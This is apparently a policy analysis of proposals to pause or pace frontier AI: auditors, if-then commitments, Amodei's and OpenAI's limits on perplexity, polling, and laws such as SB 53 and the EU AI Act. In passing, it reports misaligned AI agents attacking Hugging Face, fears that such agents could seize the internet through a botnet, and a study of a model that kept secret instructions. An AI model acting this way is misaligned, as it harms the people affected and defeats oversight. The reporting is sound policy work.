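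Alaga and Schuett describe a variation with several auditors, in which every developer would have to pause if a model failed any auditor's test. A strict auditor could then halt the whole industry, and developers who were behind might want to trigger a pause in order to catch up. Each company's own models would still get only as much scrutiny as its chosen auditor gave them. Gujarat solved a similar problem by assigning auditors at random. A government could require that here too, or it could license auditors and punish careless ones. Either remedy would bring the mutual auditor version closer to the one that needs a law.

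### When a partial pause helps

Karnofsky, who then worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause AI development immediately. Governments would halt general improvements in AI, the building of more hardware for large training runs, and research into better algorithms. They would allow another step only when it was clear how to take it with negligible risk of catastrophe, then pause again. This cycle could last for decades. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

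He doubted that campaigners would get this. He expected a call for a pause to produce only a partial ban, such as one that covered some countries, or one that stopped large training runs but left companies free to improve existing models and algorithms. Rules with many loopholes might amount to an honour system, in which the people most worried about AI left the field while the least worried raced ahead.

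His example of a partial pause that would probably help was a US law against training runs larger than the current ones, passed with broad public support and meant to last until scientists could show that the risk was limited. He would favour this even if enforcement was weak at first and other countries hadn't joined, because it would signal how serious the threat was and might lead to better enforcement later. His example of a harmful pause was a set of executive orders that had patchy enforcement, didn't affect hardware or algorithms, and would probably be cancelled by the next president.

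Neither example restricts algorithm research or includes a treaty. They differ mostly in whether people expect the pause to last. Karnofsky said he had very low confidence in either judgement, so the examples are more useful as a list of things to check than as a forecast.

Karnofsky preferred to promote if-then commitments because, as Painter also argues, people who disagree about the risk can all support them. Once companies and governments accepted that some conditions justify a pause, they could tighten those conditions. Anthropic's retreat in 2026 shows that companies can also loosen them. Karnofsky had also foreseen the danger that governments would treat company policies as sufficient. He wrote that regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than those policies.

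### From transparency to pacing

Amodei came to a combined plan gradually. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) explains why Anthropic had asked for so little before then. In 2023 and 2024, it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore spent 2025 supporting laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. It helped pass SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York. This information was meant to help legislators write more precise rules later.

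By June, he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules, mainly because Claude Mythos Preview had shown what AI could do in cyberattacks. He wanted qualified outsiders to test every model above a certain computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted the government to be able to block a model's release if the results were bad enough. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's legislative proposal, adds that developers would have to publish regular reports on their overall risk.

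He modeled the idea on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can keep an unsafe plane from flying. The comparison also shows a weakness, since the FAA had that power over the 737 MAX but lacked the information to use it. Blocking a release also would not address a model that a company uses only internally, like the one mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for companies to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

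Pacing, as he defines it, means that companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. It doesn't mean halting training. Some supporters of pacing want only a mild slowdown. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who signed an open letter on pacing that summer, as wanting a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate".

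Amodei began with embedded evaluators because he sees them as the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. He acknowledges that some coordination between companies is legally difficult and needs government support, an obstacle that Alaga and Schuett raised three years earlier.

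He still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, the models were an "almost endless gold mine" of insight, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

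Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that researchers could already learn a huge amount by studying the best models of the day. Anthropic's January 2024 experiment with a model that kept secret instructions suggests that he was at least partly right. Still, Amodei could be right that a year of study is worth more now. The pause proposed in 2023 would have let companies keep studying their existing models, so the dispute is about how much they would have learned.

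In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would require companies to assess their risks, undergo outside tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. It would also pace progress at the frontier and set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own development. The government could block risky training as well as risky releases. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

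The wait limits how often a new model can speed up research. However fast the research went, a company could put a much stronger model to work on its successor at most about four times a year with a 90-day wait, or about six times with a 60-day wait. The wait doesn't limit the size of each improvement. A company might also avoid it by making many improvements too small to count as "much stronger".

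Amodei still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he thinks companies can build it safely. But his plan is closer to a pause than this suggests. If evaluators weren't satisfied and the government blocked a company's next training run, the company would have to pause until it satisfied the evaluators.

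### OpenAI's limits

OpenAI reached a similar position that autumn. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that in early September, Jakub Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each limit.

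*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on the essay, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Downes is right that a limit that moves whenever a company shows adequate safeguards isn't permanent. But the same is true of every if-then commitment, and such a limit can still hold a company back while the safeguards are missing. Much depends on who decides whether the safeguards are adequate. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the essay names no outside verifier or government overseer, though it does say that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September and that this weakened its competitive position.

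The limits also need a unit of measurement. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model gives three successive word fragments probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the same as if each had a probability of 1/4. The model's perplexity is therefore 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options each time. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.39 here. Lower values of either mean better predictions.

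overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures from the essay. OpenAI measures its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. The last two columns convert the losses, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms and counts each word fragment separately.

| Point on OpenAI's scale | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct fragment |
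|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

Small changes in loss can thus accompany large changes in ability, and loss has been falling faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate. At the new rate it would take about five months, leaving companies little time to agree on a limit in that range.

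A limit on perplexity keeps its force as training methods improve, unlike the computing limits in MIRI's draft treaty, because perplexity measures the resulting model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls perplexity a good candidate for one of the measures people should track. He quotes a METR employee who isn't sure it is the right one for pacing but considers it much better than computing power alone.

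### Anthropic's reply on perplexity

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's own losses. He shares the aim of preventing recursive self-improvement without human oversight and considers loss an excellent research tool. His main objection is that loss measures a model only after pretraining. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers and teaches it skills like writing code and solving scientific problems.

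The OpenAI models GPT-4o, o1 and o3 show how much this second stage can add. They have roughly the same loss but different scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses. The Rupture Brief gives scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 142.5 for o1, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have treated all three as equally advanced.

If such a limit kept companies from improving pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. They could also use the time to find better training methods, then advance quickly once the limit moved.

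The companies' figures aren't comparable either, because each company measures loss on its own data. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that readers can therefore compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. A company close to a limit of 0.70 could switch to harder test material and report 0.80 for the same model. An outside evaluator with access to every company's models could prevent this by testing them all on the same secret text, and Kaplan's post does include embedded evaluators.

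Pachocki proposed combining loss with other measurements. Adding a test of the finished model would meet much of Kaplan's objection. But companies' models have repeatedly outgrown such tests, which is partly why Pachocki wanted a measure as simple as loss.

### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology at George Washington University, objects to letting Amodei answer this question. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Karpf thinks Amodei asks only for rules that favour Anthropic, such as making its rivals adopt testing practices it already has. He cites Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

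Karpf expects embedded evaluators to fail unless the government requires them and punishes companies that break the rules. He also asks who would pay them. If they earn as much as Anthropic's engineers, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company, but if they earn a fifth as much for similar work at the next desk, they will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic.

His charge that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself is less fair. Amodei had called in June for a government power to block releases, and in November he warned that big technology companies shouldn't be trusted to regulate themselves, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). But a company can influence the rules by drafting them. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* describes a confidential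 draft in which the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the 2017 WannaCry worm cost about $1 billion, so a model that could cause another WannaCry might fall just above or just below the damage threshold.

Mowshowitz is more worried about whether the safeguards would be good enough. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which careful companies set an example and rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to race too, and that its idea of "the top" is still woefully inadequate. He thinks Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that competent work and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. If Mowshowitz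 is right, evaluators could confirm that a company had met every standard even if its model was too dangerous to build.

Mowshowitz does support several details of Amodei's proposal. He strongly agrees that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even when they comply with the new rules.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leading companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competition. Compliance does cost a small company a larger share of its budget. A $1 million audit would take 10% of a startup's $10 million budget, but only 0.01% of a $10 billion budget. Amodei's testing requirement would exempt most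 startups because it applies only above a computing threshold, but it could still burden a new company trying to build frontier models.

The criticism that a slowdown protects the leader applies more to Amodei's waiting period than to OpenAI's limits, which would hold back the leading company most. A company that is three months ahead keeps its lead if every company has to wait 90 days after each major model, but if they all have to stop at the same capability limit for six months, the others catch up halfway through.

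## Which framing moves public opinion?

Governments would need new laws to block dangerous training runs or make every developer accept outside evaluators, and legislators are more likely to pass such laws if voters want them. But a framing can move voters in four ways. It can make them more worried about AI, persuade them that a danger is real, win their support for a policy, or get them to act, for example by signing a petition.

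A message can make people worry about AI without making them treat it as a priority or raise it with a politician. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites several polls in which about 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. Yet in a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, the public ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

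### Does talk of extinction distract people?

In 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a response to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The worry is that people have limited attention, so stories about extinction leave them less concerned about biased software, misinformation and lost jobs.

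*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people, all but 1,500 of them in the US. Some participants saw five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

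The table gives the average change in ratings after people read the extinction headlines. "Unclear" means that chance could easily explain the result.

| Rating | February 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000 people) | June 2024 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5)** | +0.28 | Not comparable | +0.25 |
| **AI can cause present harms (1 to 5)** | +0.18 | Not comparable | +0.12, unclear |
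| **Present harms are likely (1 to 10)** | Not asked | +0.36, unclear | +0.07, unclear |
| **Present harms would be serious (1 to 10)** | Not asked | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, unclear |

The headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The effect was less certain when the June experiment repeated the question on a ten-point scale. The only support for the distraction claim is the 0.42-point fall in May, which the larger June experiment did not reproduce.

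Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four would appear to succeed even if the headlines had no effect (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5). They therefore applied a stricter standard, which the May result narrowly missed.

In the June experiment, people in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, and rated the two as about equally serious if they happened. So the headlines raised belief in existential dangers without displacing concern about present harms. This is good evidence against the distraction claim for individual readers, at least over a few minutes. It can't rule out an effect from years of coverage, or show whether newspapers and research funders neglect present harms when they take up extinction. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that debating distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less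 alert to current ones.

### A longer argument at Harvard

Five headlines give only a weak version of the doomer case. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people who attended a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares co-wrote both the book and the study.

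The 89 people who answered both before and after estimated the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment. Their median estimate afterwards was 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimate and nobody raised it.

The full argument can evidently change newcomers' minds, at least on the day they hear it. But people who choose to attend such an event are probably more open to its message than the general public, and there was no comparison group that heard about, for example, AI and cyberattacks. The question also asked about *unimpeded* development, so the 70% is closer to Stewart's estimate for a superintelligence built tomorrow than to his overall p(doom). Some attendees may have expected people to stop development in time.

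### The messages people say would make them act

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would be most likely to get them to sign a petition, write to a politician or do something similar. There were 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which was the least.

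Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive. Existential risk came last overall. It ranked last or second-last for most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

People can easily picture losing work to AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders (*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026) that he could just see self-driving trucks running up and down his interstate day and night. According to Semafor, polling by Bentley University and Gallup found that nearly eight in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade.

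The test came from people looking for a campaign message that would mobilise the public in support of AI regulation. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, and their co-authors work at the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They take extinction seriously and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish to see that message fail. They hope that campaigns about jobs and children will lead to safety tests, independent audits and liability rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that such campaigns could achieve only shallow measures, such as age limits on chatbots.

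The survey ranks messages against one another, so it can't show how well any of them works. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 6% of readers to sign a petition and one about extinction would persuade 5%. If most people found the jobs message slightly more compelling, it could win nearly every comparison, even though it would gain a campaign only one more signature per 100 readers. Choosing a message in a survey also takes less time than phoning a representative.

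Three messages are also a small sample of what anyone could say about a theme. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the ranking of the whole mental health theme. Without it, people would have picked that theme as best and worst about equally often. A better-written warning about extinction might similarly have ranked higher.

Search data offer some evidence from actual behaviour. Worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when leading scientists and company heads signed a statement about that risk, but were very low even then. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that such data are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting political activity.

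The two studies are compatible because they measured different outcomes. Someone can read about extinction, find it a little more believable, stay just as worried about work, and still choose the jobs message as most likely to make them act. Both studies also found that people rank harms close to everyday life above extinction.

Trippenbach and colleagues' results may be out of date. They thought extinction was hard to relate to partly because nothing like it had ever happened, and they ran their test nine months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. By October 2026, Ortutay and Sanders were writing that the risk of AI escaping human control had once been science fiction but had become a more pressing concern.

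### Doom compared with a specific threat

Neither study directly compares the doomer framing with threat analysis. Hoes and Gilardi compared extinction with present harms, but most threat models in this debate concern future catastrophes.

The message test's closest comparison to doomer versus threat-analysis framing is between messages about existential risk and messages about weapons of mass destruction. The weapons messages did better and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. But people already know and fear such weapons, so the subject may have mattered more than the framing. Trippenbach and colleagues think global security worries at the time also raised the weapons scores.

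*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes an experiment that randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four passages. One was on alignment, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, one was an older warning about other technologies, and one was a vivid scenario of the near future. The fourth, a magazine article about blocking malicious uses of AI, did not discuss existential risk and served as a baseline. The experiment tests whether experts respond differently to different arguments, but the passages also differ in author, style and subject.

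A cleaner experiment would describe the same danger in both framings. Half the participants could read that an AI that escapes its developer has a given chance of ending humanity, while the other half read about the same escape as a series of steps, each with the safeguard that might stop it. Both groups would answer the same questions about pauses and audits. To reliably detect a rise in support from 50% to 55%, researchers would need roughly 1,600 people in each group, far fewer in total than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

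### From perceived risk to support for a policy

People who see AI as dangerous tend to want stronger rules. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. They measured perceived risk by asking whether AI was likely to cause human extinction, and whether it might harm the respondent, other Americans or future generations. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement averaged 3.9 for extinction and 5.1 for harm to future generations.

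They separated weak regulation, which would slow AI development, from strong regulation, which would ban AI smarter than humans, data centres big enough to train it, and sentient machines. Perceived risk predicted support for both, but more strongly for bans. The table shows how much support changed, in standard deviations, when each attitude rose by one standard deviation and the others stayed the same.

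| Attitude | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| **Perceived risk** | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| **Trust in government** | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| **Trust in AI companies** | −0.14 | No clear link |
| **Trust in AI technology** | −0.18 | −0.16 |

These are associations, so they don't show that frightening people would increase their support for a ban. A general dislike of technology could make someone both see more danger and want a ban. Even if the association were entirely causal, a short message would probably have a small effect. A message that raised perceived risk by a quarter of a standard deviation would raise support for bans by only about 0.24 points on the seven-point scale (0.25 × 0.59 × 1.63, where 1.63 is the standard deviation of ban support).

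A warning like Coxon's, which accuses AI companies of gambling with people's lives, might increase support for a slowdown by lowering trust in those companies as well as by raising perceived risk.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented regulations. Each proposal favoured either safety or innovation, put government or technology companies in charge, and applied nationally or internationally. Varying these features at random showed how much each one affected people's choices.

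People chose proposals that favoured safety about 56% of the time, compared with about 44% for those that favoured innovation. The preference for safety was about four times as strong as the preferences for government and for international rules. People who saw AI as riskier favoured safety more strongly, while left-right ideology made no difference.

The national results are less encouraging for a pause, since a treaty like MIRI's would need both China and the United States. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation to international regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. But the proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and people might feel differently about a treaty on superintelligence.

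### Pauses, tests and audits in the polls

In the Associated Press-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders report, 64% of Americans said AI was moving too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, adds that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that in a September 2026 poll, most Americans worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than halt it. That position is closer to Amodei's pacing than to MIRI's ban.

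The most detailed comparison comes from the AI Policy Institute, which studies AI and polls the public about it. In June 2026 it surveyed 1,007 likely voters, recruited from online panels that anyone can join, with a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full question wording.

In one question, voters chose between no regulation and a ban that would make "building AI systems more powerful than those currently in existence" illegal "for the time being", until research had proved them safe. They preferred the ban by 63% to 17%. When another question offered nearly the same ban alongside "regulatory guardrails", which would require safety measures and security standards for the most advanced models, voters preferred the guardrails by 66% to 21%.

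In the first question, 63% of voters preferred a temporary ban, but only 21% did in the second, so at least 42% of voters chose the ban and then abandoned it. The first result mostly measures dislike of having no rules. Supporters and opponents of a ban could each truthfully cite the figure that supports their side.

The second question also favours the guardrails. Voters were told that the guardrails would address extreme risks, for instance by stopping people from making bioweapons with AI and keeping AI under human control. Voters who believed this were choosing between a ban and safeguards that worked. People who want a pause generally want one because they doubt that anyone can build such safeguards.

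In a third question from the same survey, 82% of voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them". This proposal sounds much like a pause, but people often find it easier to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement than to choose it over an attractive alternative. The condition also resembles an if-then commitment, which may be why it appeals to people who would reject an immediate ban.

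Mandatory testing has firmer support. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that, after reading arguments from both sides, voters favoured mandatory safety tests before release by 71% to 13%. They also preferred mandatory government review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%.

The closest recent poll question on independent audits comes from a survey of 1,690 adults by the polling firm Verasight. Its report, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), found that 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before companies deploy them. A 2025 Gallup survey also found majority support for independent expert testing.

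| Remedy | Poll | What the question offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% for the ban, 17% for no regulation |
| **Pause** | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Practically the same ban, or mandatory guardrails | 21% for the ban, 66% for guardrails |
| **Mandatory testing** | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Safety tests before release, with arguments for and against | 71% in favour, 13% against |
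| **Independent review** | Verasight, July 2026 | Review of the most powerful systems before deployment | 89% in favour |
| **Power to block a system** | Verasight, July 2026 | Federal authority to stop a risky system | 80% in favour |

The table's 18-point gap between independent review and mandatory testing isn't a reliable measure of their relative popularity, because the polls asked about them differently. The AI Policy Institute presented objections to testing and let people answer "not sure". In Verasight's poll, supporters and plain opponents add up to 97% on a companion question about publishing safety-test results, which leaves almost nobody undecided. Review before deployment is also narrower than an audit of the whole company. Many people might still support a company-wide audit, but these polls didn't ask about the access and trade secrets it would involve.

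A poll's sponsor may also have an interest in the result. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, published its own poll in October 2025. Just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Support for the pause was close to the 63% who preferred a ban to no regulation.

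Competition with China, the most common objection to a slowdown, seems to weaken support without reversing it. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation even if it meant the US might lose its lead. After reading that China might continue without restrictions, 55% of respondents to the AI Policy Institute's survey supported shared international safety standards and 26% opposed them.

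### Do radical demands help moderate ones?

Calling for a pause might affect support for audits even if few voters prefer a pause to safeguards. It could make audits look like a sensible compromise, but it could also make everyone who worries about AI look extreme. The second possibility is close to Amodei's fear of a backlash and Gyges's complaint about campaigns for a ban.

A radical group can change how much support moderate groups in the same movement receive, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two experiments on the animal rights and climate movements, in which the presence of a radical group increased support for a moderate one. The increase came from radical tactics, such as destroying property, rather than a radical agenda. If AI campaigns work the same way, a peaceful demand for a pause may do little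 to make audits more popular.

The AI Policy Institute's survey can't show whether hearing about a ban changes support for audits, because it didn't compare voters who had heard about one with voters who hadn't. A pollster could test this by describing the ban to a random half of the sample before asking everyone about audits. Support has little room to rise, though, since voters already preferred guardrails to no regulation by 78% to 8%. A radical campaign might have more effect on how high voters rank AI among the country's problems.

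## How have the two framings shaped policy?

In 2023 senior officials began repeating warnings that AI could wipe out humanity, but none of their governments paused AI development. The laws that followed mostly concern specific threats and require companies to disclose how they handle those threats. In 2026 more than a thousand AI employees and several company heads asked for slower progress, and the US government obtained a promise of voluntary audits.

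This record seems to favour threat analysis, but politicians can borrow a framing's language without being moved by its arguments. Influence is more plausible if:

- officials changed course soon after hearing the framing, and no other event explains the change
- they gave it as a reason in their own words
- they copied its wording into laws
- they would probably have done something different without it

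The last condition is the hardest to establish. One clue is the Obama White House's October 2016 report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which described a scenario in which superintelligent machines left people "extinct at worst" but concluded that such concerns should have "little impact on current policy". So American officials knew the argument years before anyone acted on it. The obvious change was the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which let the public see what AI could do.

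### Extinction in official speeches

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the one-sentence statement, signed by leading scientists and company heads, that called for governments to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. That September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated its warning to the European Parliament, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) point out in the journal *AI and Ethics*. In an October speech the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, and he announced a government AI Safety Institute.

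These speeches are the clearest evidence that the doomer framing reached governments, but weaker evidence that it changed what governments did. The British institute grew out of a task force that ministers had announced in April 2023, a month before the statement.

The framing also changed in official documents. Six days after Sunak's speech, the EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. The declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but doesn't mention extinction. It singles out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The new institute's main job was to test models for dangerous abilities.

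The US response was similar. In July 2023, four months after the pause letter, seven companies promised President Biden that they would test their models before release, partly with outside experts. In October Biden ordered developers to report very large training runs and the results of their safety tests. Trump cancelled that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

### What the laws require

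California's SB 1047 came closest to putting a halt into law. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored the bill, which would have covered only the largest and most expensive models. It would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year and to be able to shut their models down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

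Bareis and colleagues call the bill's framing alarmist and quote a passage about models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Yet a threat analyst would recommend most of the bill's duties, so it combined the two framings.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto letter, he objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost, when smaller specialised ones could be just as dangerous, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. He still accepted that there was a danger, and wrote that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. The letter may not give all his reasons, since Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed the bill.

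Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which still addressed catastrophic risk but dropped most of the controls. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It also outlines threat models in which an AI model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. Legislators removed an earlier draft's requirement for annual audits starting in 2030.

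Some of this wording has spread. The confidential federal draft that TechSpot described in 2026 uses the same two figures. New York's RAISE Act also ended up similar to SB 53. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban, and signed the act that December.

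The EU's AI Act began in 2021 as a law mainly about uses of AI such as hiring and policing, and negotiators added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. Companies can show that they comply with those rules by following a code of practice, which covers four severe risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Bareis and colleagues see a sign of influence in the choice of Yoshua Bengio to chair one of the groups that wrote the code. They are probably right, since loss of control is one of the four risks.

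The code requires developers to have independent outsiders evaluate their most powerful models, with two exceptions. A developer can skip the evaluation if the model is as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. With so few evaluators available, the second exception could matter a lot.

| | Must developers disclose? | Must they have an independent audit? | Can an authority block a release? |
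|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act and code of practice** | Yes, mostly to the regulator | The code asks for outside evaluation, with exceptions | Yes, the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| **California, SB 53** | Yes, safety plans, reports on new models and serious incidents | No | No |
| **New York, RAISE Act (from 2027)** | Yes, and incidents within 72 hours | No | No |
| **California, SB 1047 (vetoed)** | Yes | Yes, every year | Yes, through the courts |

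The outside evaluation in the EU code is also narrower than an audit of a whole company, because it concerns a particular model.

The US has no general federal law of this kind. However, *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in June 2026. Mythos returned in a limited form after the company added safeguards. This resembled an if-then commitment, except that the government enforced it. The White House also set up a voluntary review that can give officials up to 30 days of early access to a new model.

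### From safety to security

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. A few days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which it said would focus on crime and national security and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

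The British institute's work changed less than its name did, and it still studies how people might lose control of AI. The word "security" suits threat analysis because it suggests attackers and defences. It was also less likely to antagonise an American administration that disliked the word "safety". The change of president explains the new names better than any new argument about risk does.

### The appeals of 2026

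Demands for a slowdown were much stronger in 2026 than in 2023, and more of them came from inside AI companies. On July 28 more than 1,100 of their employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the call.

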